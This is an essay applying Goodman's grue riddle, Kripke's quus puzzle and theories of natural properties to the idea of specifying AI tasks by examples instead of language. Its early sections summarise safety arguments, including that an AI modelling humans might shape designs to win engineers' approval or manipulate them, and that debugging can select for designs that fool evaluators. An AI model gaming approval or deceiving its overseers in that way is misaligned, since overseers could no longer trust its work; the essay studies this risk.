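# Goodman's Grue Problem as an Argument Against Specifying AI Tasks Without Language

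## Giving a machine a task by examples, and the grue objection

The new riddle of induction, set out by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman in 1955, is a problem in the philosophy of science. The problem is to explain why people accept some generalizations from past cases as reasonable guesses about new ones and reject others that fit the past cases equally well. Goodman illustrated it with an invented colour word, "grue". The same problem arises for a machine that learns from examples, because it has to settle on one of the many rules that fit them. Some AI safety researchers would like to build systems that know a great deal about a technical subject and very little about people. Examples seem a good way to give such a system its tasks, since it would not have to learn a human language. The grue objection is that examples keep out less information about people than they seem to, because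 whatever leads the machine to the rule its user had in mind is itself information about people.

### Programming by example

In programming by example, a user supplies input-output pairs and the software produces a program from them. Le, Raza and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Program Synthesis*, consider it ideal for people who cannot write code, because pairs are short and easy to provide. A prominent example is FlashFill, a feature Microsoft released in Excel 2013. The user types the wanted result beside a cell or two, and the software fills in the rest of the column. In one of the paper's examples, two pairs specify how to reformat telephone numbers, without the user having to explain what an area code is: "323-708-7700" should become "(323) 708-7700", and "555.988.0139" should become "(555) 988.0139".

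The system then searches for a program in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose operations the designers chose for one kind of task. FlashFill's operations cut pieces out of strings, join them, insert fixed text and choose between cases. The DSL fixes the hypothesis space, which is the set of programs the system can consider at all. Write the language as $L$ and the user's pairs as $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$. The programs that fit are

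$$V=\{P\in L : P(x_i)=y_i \text{ for every } i=1,\dots,n\}.$$

Le and colleagues estimate that such sets can contain up to around $10^{50}$ programs. Every program in $V$ reproduces the user's pairs, but the programs can differ on any other input, and the system has to return one of them.

### The case for systems without human models

Spreadsheet users give examples because it is convenient. AI safety researchers have a different reason to be interested in examples, which comes from proposals for domain-restricted AI, a system that is capable in one technical field but knows little about people or itself. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a version called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to check that it doesn't reason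 about anything outside its isolated environment.

Much of the reasoning behind this comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, and Kumar worked at DeepMind and was a MIRI associate. They use "human models" to mean models that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences or approval, along with models that imitate other parts of human thinking. The grue objection needs a slightly wider definition, in which a human model is information that lets a system predict human preferences, judgements or behaviour. A system can have more or less of this information, and different kinds of it.

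Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about how to check an AI's work. They imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its engineers first try it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting evidence. If the AI knows about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good to the engineers probably is good. But an AI that has also learned what people approve of may have shaped its design to win approval, which makes the engineers' approval weaker evidence that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. As the student's score rises, it shows less about what the student knows. They want what they call an independent audit, in which the examiner's judgement has not already influenced what is being examined.

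Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem. When engineers repeatedly reject designs that look bad and then debug the system, they select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts between versions of the system, not within the system's own optimization.

If a bug made a system pursue an objective without limit, Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer that objective to be something abstract, like solving puzzles, rather than anything close to human preferences. Their toy case is an accidental minus sign in front of the objective. This error would be dangerous in a system meant to solve puzzles, but it would make a system meant to satisfy human preferences aim at what people most want to avoid. Encoding human values accurately also carries a risk, because a system that cares about them gives other actors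 something to threaten.

They also hold that modelling people is very close to manipulating them "in design space". A good psychological model shows what mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook, so a small design error could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. They add two more speculative concerns, that detailed models of people might be capable of suffering and that the models might contain agent-like parts with their own aims. They expect the agent-like parts to add little risk.

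MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) highlighted the practical recommendation to model humans either very well or not at all, and to decide early which to do. This makes the grue objection more pressing, because a designer who has chosen not to model humans will want to know about any route by which information about people gets back in.

The same designer has to tell the system what to do, which Kumar and Garrabrant admit is hard. Someone must turn a useful task into a precise one that does not depend on knowledge of people, and only humans, or systems that do not model humans, can do this. Using English is awkward because systems generally learn it from human writing, and Kumar and Garrabrant expect training on human text and video to produce human models much more readily than training in a virtual world. This is the appeal of language-free specification, which means telling a system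 what to do without natural-language instructions. Kumar and Garrabrant do not discuss programming by example, but it appears to meet their requirement, since the user translates the task into examples and the machine receives only strings.

### Two examples and three rules

Suppose a user has a long column of names and wants their initials. She types "AL" next to "Ada Lovelace" and "AT" next to "Alan Turing". Row 3 holds "Ludwig van Beethoven" and row 1,001 holds "Grace Hopper". At least three rules fit her two examples.

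| Rule | Ada Lovelace | Alan Turing | Ludwig van Beethoven (row 3) | Grace Hopper (row 1,001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of each word | AL | AT | LvB | GH |
| All capital letters | AL | AT | LB | GH |
| First letters up to row 1,000, then the same letters reversed | AL | AT | LvB | HG |

A person could plausibly have meant either "first letter of each word" or "all capital letters", and the two rules give different outputs for Beethoven. This is ordinary ambiguity. Nobody who wanted initials would have meant the reversal after row 1,000, yet the two examples support it equally well.

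Goodman's predicate has the same construction. A thing is grue if someone first observes it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019), which applies the riddle to machine learning, stresses that "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have equal support from the data but predict different colours for the next emerald after *t*. No stone has to change colour, because the predicate sorts stones by when people first see them. Goodman called "green" projectible, meaning that its observed instances support extending it to new cases, and he denied this of "grue". He explained the difference by people's long record of making predictions with "green". *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle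 of induction* (2025) separates this from David Hume's older problem, which asks what justifies any prediction from past regularities. Goodman accepted that nothing does, and asked why some conjectures still count as legitimate when others with the same evidence do not.

In the initials example, row 1,000 corresponds to *t*. A grue-like rule is one that fits every example given but changes outside them in a way no ordinary user would intend.

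One more example usually removes much of the ordinary ambiguity. If the user types "LB" beside Ludwig van Beethoven, that rules out "first letter of each word" but leaves "first letters of the first and last words" and "all capital letters", which a name like John Maynard Keynes would distinguish. Extra examples help much less against grue-like rules. The user can fill in a hundred more rows, and a reversal at row 1,000 will still fit. If she also checks row 1,001, a reversal at row 2,000 will still fit. Users do not check that far anyway. Le and colleagues quote John Walkenbach, a writer of Excel textbooks, who expected many people to glance at a few filled cells and assume that FlashFill had worked.

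The learner also needs different knowledge in each case. To choose between "LvB" and "LB", it needs to know something about how people treat the "van" in a name like Beethoven's, which is knowledge about people. To avoid the reversal, it may need only a general preference for rules that ignore row numbers. So Goodman's riddle yields endless unwanted rules, but the need for human knowledge is clearest in ordinary ambiguity. An argument that conflates the two will prove less than it seems to.

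### The objection, step by step

The grue objection to language-free specification runs as follows.

1. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, and those rules disagree about inputs outside the set.
2. A learner that returns one rule therefore needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it choose one rule over others that fit the same examples. (A prior is an inductive bias in the form of probabilities that the learner assigns to rules before it sees any example.)
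3. The learner is useful only if its bias favours the rule that the user means.
4. Users frame the rules they mean in human concepts, such as "word", "initial" or "green".
5. A bias that favours such rules therefore carries a human model, and the designers have put into the bias what they kept out of the instructions.

The full chain is a reconstruction. Several authors published parts of it for their own purposes, but none draws the conclusion in step 5 from steps 1 to 4.

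People who build these systems generally accept that examples underdetermine the rule. Le and colleagues call examples an "under-specification" of the program that the user wants. The claim can also be proved, because changing the output of any rule that fits on a single input that the user never showed produces another rule that fits. The proof assumes that the learner can represent the altered rule, and a DSL may prevent that. A FlashFill program receives a row's cells but not its number, so it cannot express the reversal after row 1,000 unless the sheet has a column of row numbers. But the language allows conditions and fixed strings, so it can express "first letters, except that a name with a hyphen gives XX", which also fits Lovelace and Turing. A stricter language could exclude that rule too, but its designers would then have built their preference into the choice of operations.

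The need for a bias therefore follows almost by definition. The only apparent alternative is to ask the user. Le and colleagues built a component that examines the programs still consistent with the examples and asks the question that would best separate them, such as whether Beethoven should give "LvB" or "LB". It scores each possible question by how much ambiguity the answer would remove and asks only those that score above a threshold, so the method still relies on a judgement about which doubts deserve attention. Experiments on trained networks are also relevant to the need for a bias, since they can show which rule a learner adopts when its designers never wrote a preference down.

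The best evidence that a useful bias must match what users mean is the record of systems in use. Le and colleagues report that builders mostly rely on ranking the candidate programs, which helps a good deal but is "not a complete solution". The bias only has to rank the intended rule above its rivals on the tasks people bring, and it might do that without resembling human judgement anywhere else.

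Cameron Buckner and Scott Aaronson disagree about step 4. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Buckner relates Goodman's riddle to deep learning and says we sense that green things belong together because that sense was useful to our ancestors. He also discusses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. People find the features responsible incomprehensible, so a network can evidently come to rely on predicates that no user would choose. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson argues that the riddle has more to do with the world than with human concepts, and that someone who defines basic terms "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. If Aaronson is right, a learner could arrive at "green" by studying emeralds,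 without studying people.

Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Green emeralds grue diamonds*, supports Aaronson's side with an example. He imagines a planet where several green suns are always visible and a blue sun rises and sets. Diamonds there look green when the blue sun is down and blue when it is up, and the inhabitants have an everyday word for such things. Armstrong's "grue" things, unlike Goodman's, actually change colour with the time of day. Because diamonds are hard, the inhabitants can test for the property without knowing the time. Their word refers to roughly the property that people on Earth call "white". Armstrong concludes that a category is natural relative to the universe its users live in, and he warns that a powerful AI could alter the facts that make a category natural.

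"Green" may well belong to the world in this sense, but "word" and "capital letter" do not, because people invented them and no amount of physics would lead a learner to prefer them. So the objection looks stronger for spreadsheets than for the subjects a domain-restricted AI would work on. Experiments on how people generalize can show which concepts they use, and comparing learners with different training can show whether those concepts are unique to people.

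Step 5 has the least published support. The closest is a short post by Robert Miles (2022), *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*. Miles considers a plan from research on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a trained model to report truthfully what it has worked out. The plan is to teach a system human concepts through factual questions with true answers, such as whether a diamond is on its pedestal, without trying to teach it human values. Miles claims that this fails in situations far from the data, because people revise their concepts when they meet something strange enough, and how they revise them depends on what they care about, which the factual answers leave out.

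If Miles is right, a learner that must follow its users into unfamiliar situations needs to know their values, and that knowledge is close to the main thing Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to exclude. But his post sketches an argument without proving it, and its cases are exotic, unlike a column of names. For everyday tasks, someone would have to show that a bias towards human-like rules lets a system predict what people will prefer or do. Kumar and Garrabrant grant that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about whoever set them, but knowing that someone prefers "LB" to "LvB" would not help a system much in manipulating anyone.

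## Philosophical arguments about which predicates can be projected

Aaronson traced the merit of "green" to the world, and Buckner traced it to people's inherited sense of similarity. Philosophers have argued over the same choice since Goodman showed, before he coined the word "grue", that logic alone does not settle which predicates should be projected.

### Marbles, emeralds and the symmetry argument

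In *A Query on Confirmation*, Goodman (1946) imagined drawing a marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to and including VE day, when the Second World War ended in Europe. Every marble is red, so people would expect a red one the next day. He then defined a predicate "S" that applies to red marbles drawn by VE day and to marbles of any other color drawn later. All ninety-nine marbles are S. If a long run of positive cases were enough to support a prediction, people should also expect the hundredth marble to be S, and therefore not red.

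Goodman was arguing against Carl Hempel, Rudolf Carnap and others, who hoped to define in logical terms how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Their definitions could not distinguish the two predictions, because a list of sentences about S has the same form as a list about red. Their theories did keep "red" and "S" out of the same formal language by requiring basic predicates to be logically independent, but Goodman answered that a language with only "S" is as admissible as one with only "red". S can also be defined without mentioning time. If the next marble is called $a_{100}$, S can mean "red and not $a_{100}$, or $a_{100}$ and not red", and the ninety-nine red marbles fit this predicate as well. A spreadsheet rule that gives ordinary initials for every name except one has the same form.

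*A Query on Confirmation* has a second example, which came out of a conversation between Hempel, Goodman and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After ninety-six tosses most people would bet heavily that the next three will be non-red, non-red and red. On the theory that Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had proposed, the support for this bet depends on how one describes the record. If each toss counts as one thing, two thirds of the things have been non-red and one third red, and the prediction gets

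$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}=\tfrac{4}{27}\approx 0.15.$$

If each run of three tosses counts as one thing, all thirty-two runs have followed the pattern, and the same prediction gets a value of 1.

The first description left out the order of the tosses, but Goodman thought that requiring a complete description would prevent any pattern from repeating, because it would include the date of every toss and dates never recur. And if the ninety-six tosses had come out in a jumble, treating the whole jumble as one unit would fully support the prediction that the next ninety-six would repeat it exactly. People do pick the right patterns, but the criteria they use "so far seem to have escaped discovery and formulation".

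Goodman's emerald example first appeared in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he also answered the most natural objection to "grue", that the word is artificial because its definition mentions a time and combines two colours. His reply introduced a companion word, "bleen". A thing is bleen if someone first observes it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is green. "Grue" and "bleen" sort the same stones differently from "green" and "blue".

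| Stone | In English | In the grue language |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observes it before *t*; it looks like grass | green | grue |
| Someone observes it before *t*; it looks like the sky | blue | bleen |
| Nobody observes it before *t*; it looks like grass | green | bleen |
| Nobody observes it before *t*; it looks like the sky | blue | grue |

Reading the table from right to left defines "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen". A thing is green if someone observes it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is bleen. For a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word whose definition includes a time and combines two properties.

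Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, observes that nobody in the debate disputes these definitions, and that because of them, whether a word's definition includes a time, or whether the word has a definition at all, depends on the language. Carnap had answered the 1946 paper by proposing that purely qualitative properties are projectible. As the table shows, this doesn't help by itself, because speakers of the two languages will disagree about which properties are purely qualitative. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, shows that a ban on mentions of time fails under either wording. If the ban covers only words that explicitly mention a time, it still allows "grue", and if it covers every word that could be defined using a time, it rules out all predicates.

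The same symmetry applies to the design of a DSL. A designer could choose "first letters up to row 1,000, then the same letters reversed" as a basic operation, along with its mirror image, which reverses the letters up to row 1,000 and not afterward. Defining ordinary initials would then require a condition on the row number. Logic doesn't forbid this choice, so sensible designers must have some other reason for avoiding it.

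Elliott Sober objects to the way Goodman tied all this to confirmation. Goodman held that instances confirm a lawlike generalization such as "all emeralds are green" and fail to confirm an accidental one such as "all emeralds are grue". Sober rejects this and treats the problem with probabilities. In the simplest version, both hypotheses predict with certainty that every emerald people examine before *t* will be green. When those observations $E$ come in, Bayes's rule multiplies the two probabilities by the same factor, so that

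$$\frac{P(\text{all green}\mid E)}{P(\text{all grue}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{all green})}{P(\text{all grue})}.$$

The observed emeralds raise the probability of "all grue", but not relative to that of "all green", so any advantage "green" has must come from the prior. One can therefore read the philosophers' answers to Goodman as proposals about where a reasonable prior comes from. A designer who wants to keep human information out of a machine needs to know whether that prior comes from people.

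### Goodman's answer: the record of past projections

Goodman argues that whether a predicate can be projected depends entirely on how people have used predicates in the past. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used it in many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". Words that pick out the same things share a record, so predictions made with the French "vert" also count towards "green". A newly coined predicate can also inherit some entrenchment from related predicates that people have already used in predictions.

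The theory applies to hypotheses that have some positive instances, no counterexamples, and some cases still unexamined. In the later version of the theory, when two such hypotheses conflict, one overrides the other if its predicates are better entrenched and it does not conflict with a still better entrenched hypothesis. A hypothesis is projectible if all the hypotheses that conflict with it are overridden. "All emeralds are green" overrides "all emeralds are grue", and no hypothesis overrides "all emeralds are green".

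When two conflicting hypotheses are equally well entrenched, neither overrides the other and neither is projectible until there is more evidence. In the initials example, Goodman's rules exclude the grue-like reversal after row 1,000, since nobody has a history of predicting with such a rule. They do not clearly favor either "first letter of each word" or "all capital letters", because people have long used both, so this ordinary ambiguity remains.

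Critics find the theory too dependent on historical accident. If our ancestors had predicted with "grue", then by these rules "grue" would be the projectible predicate and people would be right to expect blue emeralds. Goodman accepted that projectibility rests on habit. He thought people judge "green" projectible because they habitually project it, rather than the other way round. He based this on his view, which Speaks sets out, that accepted practice justifies the rules that codify it, and those rules justify particular inferences, in both deduction and induction. This will not satisfy anyone who wants a reason to trust the practice itself, but Goodman thought there was no such reason.

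A more practical worry is how to handle new concepts. Luigi Scorzato, in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, demands a general rule that covers new cases, and argues that a list of the choices scientists have made would be useless for interpreting the next one. Goodman's rules do better than a list, but when scientists invent concepts quickly, they will often be comparing new ones that have little record of past use.

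If Goodman is right, a machine that chooses well among rules must draw on a record of how people have used predicates, and step 4 of the grue objection holds for emeralds as much as for initials. The record might still be small. A ranking of predicates by past use contains information about people, but little about what they enjoy or fear.

### Quine's answer: inherited similarity

In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) traced our habit of projecting some predicates and not others to something more basic than language. He defined a projectible predicate as one that is true of all and only the things of a kind, and he tied kinds to similarity. Two green emeralds, for example, are more similar than two grue emeralds of which only one is green. The negation of a projectible predicate need not be projectible, since the things that are not ravens (shoes, rivers, prime numbers) form no kind.

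Quine held that some standard of similarity must be innate, because no animal could learn without one. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his example from behavioural psychology, in which an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without a prior sense of similarity, the animal would find every new stimulus equally like the red circle and could never form a habit.

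Natural selection shaped the sense of similarity to fit the world, because animals whose sense of similarity matched the regularities around them made better predictions and left more descendants. In a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine adds that this inherited standard changes as a person matures, and that science eventually replaces it with a similarity "determined by scientific hypotheses". Colour, for example, dominates human judgements of likeness, but Quine thought it too superficial to mark out kinds in physics.

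Quine called the scientific standing of similarity dubious. One can define similarity by counting kinds, so that A is more like B than like C if A shares more kinds with B than with C, but this requires an existing stock of kinds. Defining kinds by similarity is no easier. One such definition counts a set as a kind if its members resemble one another more than an outsider resembles some member. Goodman pointed out that the set of all red round things, red wooden things and round wooden things meets this definition, although nobody would call it a kind.

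The appeal to evolution also has a gap, because selection up to today can't have favoured ancestors who grouped things by green over ancestors who grouped them by grue. If *t* is still in our future, both groups would have found ripe fruit and avoided predators equally well. Predicting that green-groupers will do better after *t* means projecting from the past, which is what needed explaining. Charges of circularity did not trouble Quine. He saw philosophy as part of science and didn't think it had to justify induction from outside science. He was content to explain human induction with the best available biology.

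Even if he is right about this, his answer attributes the bias to both the animal that has it and the world that shaped it. Since other animals also have such a standard, a learner could have one without knowing anything specific about human beings. A learner with the scientific standard might not need the animal one. This suits a domain-restricted AI well, provided its tasks concern chemistry.

### Lewis's answer: properties that are natural in themselves

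In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis argued that a few properties are perfectly natural, whatever anyone thinks or says about them. Things that share such a property resemble each other in some real respect, and physics aims to discover these properties. Mass and electric charge are the usual candidates. Other properties are less natural, to a degree that depends roughly on how simply they can be defined from the perfectly natural ones. On this view, the symmetry in Goodman's table shows only that two languages can define each other's words, and does not settle which words name the more natural properties.

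Speaks presents a simple form of this reply, in which induction is reliable only for properties that are in some sense natural, and grue fails because it depends on observation. But observations made before *t* cannot show which properties are natural, because they would have been the same if grue were the natural property and green the contrived one. Someone who follows Lewis therefore needs a prior bias towards the properties she takes to be natural, which she cannot get from looking at emeralds.

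Lewis argued that philosophers already need the distinction between natural and unnatural predicates to make sense of laws, causes and resemblance, so using it against grue requires no further commitment. He did not prove that human predicates are the natural ones. A designer who accepts his argument would be justified in giving a machine concepts from physics and a preference for short definitions in terms of them, though the length of a definition depends on the language it is written in.

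Ordinary tasks often involve properties that are very unnatural by this standard. "Capital letter" is one, because its definition in terms of mass and charge would be enormous. Even "green" does poorly, since surfaces reflect green light for many unrelated physical reasons. If a machine's bias comes entirely from naturalness, the machine will do best in fundamental physics and badly at ordinary tasks such as working in Excel.

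### Jackson's answer: what would have happened otherwise

The philosopher Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that the mistake lies in the inference, not in the predicate. In one of his examples, someone has seen only cooked lobsters, all of them red. She shouldn't conclude that lobsters in the sea are red if she knows that cooking turned hers red. Before projecting a property from observed things to unobserved ones, one has to check that the observed things would still have had it without whatever sets them apart.

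If *t* is now, as Warren assumes, a green emerald that somebody has observed is grue. If nobody had observed it, it would still have been green but not grue, because an unobserved thing has to be blue to count as grue. The emerald is grue only because somebody observed it, just as the lobsters are red only because somebody cooked them. Arruda (2022), in *Uma alternativa contrafactual ao paradoxo 'grue'*, reports that Jackson also criticized Goodman's definition for joining properties that have no legitimate connection.

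Jackson's answer originally required people to know these counterfactual facts, but later versions require less. Samir Okasha's and Alfred Schramm's versions require only that people believe them, and Peter Godfrey-Smith's requires only that they be true.

A believer in grue can reply that, had nobody observed this emerald, it would still have been grue and therefore blue, which restores Goodman's symmetry between green and grue. Adina Roskies raised this objection against Jackson, arguing that any argument for his counterfactuals begs the question against someone who accepts the opposite ones.

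Warren replies that the symmetry is no longer exact. Everyone agrees on the definitions of "green" and "grue", but a person who thinks emeralds would have been blue if unobserved disagrees about how the physical world works. Optics and chemistry give good reasons to reject her claim. Scientists built up these fields through observation and inference to the best explanation, and it is fair to rely on that whole body of theory when someone introduces a strange new predicate. Warren credits a neglected 1976 paper by John Moreland with the underlying point that deciding which hypotheses are worth considering as explanations is separate from deciding which of them to project.

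Christopher Dorst has a more radical version of the challenge. Philosophers usually evaluate "if nobody had observed it" by asking what holds in the most similar possible worlds where nobody did. A speaker of the grue language thinks that grue things look alike, so to him the most similar world is one where the unobserved emerald is blue. Warren answers that someone who used "similar" in this way would no longer mean what English speakers mean by "similar" or "would", and the dispute would become verbal. This answer doesn't seem to be enough. The two speakers may be using different words, but if they project their predicates they will still bet on different colours for the next emerald, and choosing between those bets again requires the appeal to optics and chemistry.

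Jackson's answer depends on facts about the world, but only a learner that already has a good theory of the world can use it. A program that receives only two spreadsheet rows cannot tell whether the outputs depend on the row number, so someone has to build that information in.

### Gärdenfors and Scorzato: convex concepts and direct measurement

Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, offered a geometrical test in 1990. He represented things as points in a conceptual space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, size or time. A natural property, he proposed, fills a convex region, which means that if two points belong to the region, so does every point on the straight line between them. Written out, for any points $x$ and $y$ in a region $R$,

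$$\lambda x+(1-\lambda)y\in R \quad\text{for every } \lambda \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 1.$$

Green passes, at least roughly, because any hue between two greens is green. Grue fails in a simplified space whose two dimensions are wavelength, standing in for colour, and the day on which someone first observes the stone. A 550-nanometre stone first seen one day before *t* is green, so it is grue. A 470-nanometre stone first seen three days after *t* is blue, so it is also grue. Halfway between them is a 510-nanometre stone first seen one day after *t*, which is not grue because it is green but was first seen after *t*.

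But the convexity test depends on the choice of dimensions. A speaker of the grue language can replace the hue axis with a grue–bleen axis, and in the resulting space grue is convex and green is not. If the reply is that human perception supplies hue, not grue, as a dimension, then projectibility again depends on people.

Scorzato tries to break this tie with facts about measurement. Richard Swinburne had already noted a similar asymmetry: people can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date, but they need the date to tell that it is grue. Scorzato starts from the fact that scientists report a single direct measurement as a central value with an unbroken range of error around it. A thermometer may show that a room is at 20 degrees, give or take one, but a single reading never shows "either 20 or 30 degrees, give or take one". He postulates that the error range of a direct measurement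 must be convex.

Suppose someone measures an emerald's colour very close to *t*, using a colorimeter and a clock that each have a small error. In terms of colour and time, her result is a single box. The box splits in two when she translates it into grue and bleen, because she doesn't know whether she made the observation before or after *t*. She can measure grue only indirectly, with a colorimeter and a clock.

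Scorzato considers the objection that someone could build a device that detects grue and nothing else. If the device reports one big box covering both the green and blue parts of grue, it is less accurate than existing instruments. If it reports a smaller box, its readings are falsely precise. To get a single box that is also accurate, the inventor would have to postulate new laws of electrodynamics and a new observable quantity, and she would still need the ordinary ones for all the objects that stay green. Her theory would then be more complex than the standard one. A more mundane problem is that, long after *t*, nobody can tell whether a green emerald is grue or bleen without a record of when people first saw it.

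He does not think convexity is sufficient. It would rule out good theories, because physics relies on concepts that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark. It would also let in bad ones, since a simple rule with a long list of exceptions can use nothing but convex properties. He therefore adds a measure of complexity. The complexity of a theory is the length of its assumptions in their shortest equivalent formulation,

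$$\mathcal{C}(M)=\min_{M'\equiv M}\ \text{length}\,[P(M')],$$

where $P(M')$ is the list of assumptions in a formulation $M'$. Two formulations count as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and also allow the same measurements with the same precision.

The requirement about measurements is meant to block a general form of Goodman's trick. Anyone can invent a symbol Ξ that stands for all the laws of her theory together, write the theory as "Ξ = 0", and claim to have a single short assumption. Scorzato replies that she generally can't measure Ξ directly with the required precision, so she has changed the theory, not just rewritten it. One of his examples is the joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and that everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer can hide the exception for these supposed residents inside a new concept, "Ξ-people",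 which means everyone except them. But then every survey about people, on any topic, would have to ask whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld.

Scorzato's answer gives the most detailed reason of these for locating the asymmetry in the world. A defender of grue could attack its reliance on "direct" measurements. Scorzato grants that the line between direct and derived measurements is largely conventional, and that scientists can test a choice of basic measurements only together with the rest of their theory. He claims only that his rule describes how scientists choose theories, not that simpler theories are more likely to be true. The published tests he lists are his own.

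The argument also applies poorly to spreadsheets. It relies heavily on measurement uncertainty, but a computer reads the letters in a cell and the row number with no uncertainty, so there is no error box to split near row 1,000. The argument's preference for shorter assumptions still counts against the reversal, but applying that preference requires an agreed set of basic operations.

### Predictions and specifications

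The emerald case concerns prediction, and observation settles whether a prediction is correct. If a miner digs up an emerald the day after *t* and finds it is green, the people who projected "green" were right, whatever language they speak.

A task specification has a different standard of success. The correct output for "Ludwig van Beethoven" is the one the user meant, and studying Beethoven or the alphabet could not show otherwise. Even Jackson's counterfactual test depends on a fact about the user. The reversal is wrong because she would still have wanted "AT" if Alan Turing's name had been in row 1,001.

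People sometimes intend rules that would not count as natural under any theory of natural properties. If the sales-tax rate rises on 1 January, for example, a bookkeeper wants one rule for sales before that date and another for sales from then on. Her rule has the same form as "grue", and a machine that replaced it with a single, more natural rule would get her accounts wrong. A rule is grue-like because no ordinary user would intend it, and we can't tell that from its logical form.

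The difference between the user's concepts and natural properties only partly disappears when the task is scientific. Suppose a chemist gives a machine copper, silver and gold as examples and asks for more substances of the same sort. These are the three metals that conduct electricity best at room temperature, and they also share a column of the periodic table. Aluminium conducts nearly as well as gold but belongs to a different column, so the machine has to work out which similarity she had in mind. Both are scientific properties, so a bias towards natural properties would exclude "conducts well until 2030" without choosing between them.

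The chemist can let physical facts settle part of what she means. If she means "whatever feature of their structure makes these three conduct so well", a learner can identify that feature by doing physics, even if she has never heard of it. She still has to convey that she is interested in conductivity. She could do this by having the machine measure conductivity with an instrument and setting it to maximize the reading. She chooses that goal, but the machine can act on it without modeling her.

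Step 4 of the grue objection therefore holds to different degrees in different tasks. In a task about metals, the part of the bias that excludes grue-like rules could come from the world. The part that settles ordinary ambiguity has to come from the person who set the task, whether the task is about physics or spreadsheets. That person may only have to choose between two properties.

### Whether words escape the problem

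If examples leave so much open, it is tempting to conclude that the user should just say what she wants. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives a reason to doubt that this helps. Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and now meets the sum 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant a different function, "quus", which Kripke defined as

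$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

All her past sums fit both functions. If she meant quus, then the answer that agrees with her past meaning is 5.

She may protest that she was following a rule, not extrapolating from old sums. To add two numbers, she counts out one heap of marbles, counts out another, pushes them together and counts the result. The sceptic can treat "count" as he treated "plus" and suggest that she meant "quount", which agrees with counting except when the heap was formed by joining two heaps, one of which contained 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Any rule she cites to fix the meaning of a word uses other words, which she has also applied only finitely many times.

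Kripke's puzzle is more radical than grue in one respect. The emerald will have some colour after *t* whether or not anyone can predict it today, but Kripke's sceptic claims that nothing makes it true that the woman meant plus, even given full knowledge of her past behaviour and state of mind. Her dispositions don't obviously settle what she meant. She is disposed to say 125, but she is also disposed to forget to carry now and then, and those slips are mistakes, not part of what she means by "plus". Some numbers are too long for her to add in a lifetime, so she has no disposition about them.

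A designer can set the deepest version of this puzzle aside, since a machine does its job if the user accepts its answers. But instructions in language are still underdetermined, as examples are. Suppose the user types "give the initials of each name". People have applied the word "initials" to a finite number of names, and their usage fits both the ordinary meaning and one on which the letters swap places after row 1,000 of this particular sheet. If underdetermination were enough reason to distrust examples, it would also be enough reason to distrust English. Warren groups grue and quus with Quine's "gavagai" case, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and can't tell from behaviour alone whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts".

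Kripke's own resolution, which he credits to Wittgenstein, suggests a good reply in defence of language. People say that someone means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with the community's often enough, and the community corrects her when they don't. Using a word therefore draws on a large body of shared practice. Someone who has learned "initials" has learned to continue as others do, so typing the word to her is like giving her thousands of examples along with the habit of extending them in the usual way. Goodman's theory also supports this reply, since his record of past projections is mostly a record of what people have predicted in words.

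Lewis offered a solution that relies less on the community. In the 1983 paper he argued that addition is a more natural meaning than quus, so an interpreter should assume the woman means addition unless her behaviour suggests otherwise. He extended the idea to desires. An interpreter should assume that a man wants a long life, rather than a long life on condition that he wasn't born on a Monday. If Lewis is right, the world helps determine what people mean as well as what will happen. It helps most with words for sums and metals, and much less with words like "initials".

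The appeal to shared practice explains why a short English instruction often works better than two examples. But it doesn't answer Kumar and Garrabrant's concern, because the practice that makes "initials" clear is itself information about people, and a machine generally learns it from human writing, which is also full of flattery, threats and advertising. Shared practice also doesn't settle every case. Two fluent speakers can agree on what "initials" means and still disagree about whether Beethoven's include the "v" from "van".

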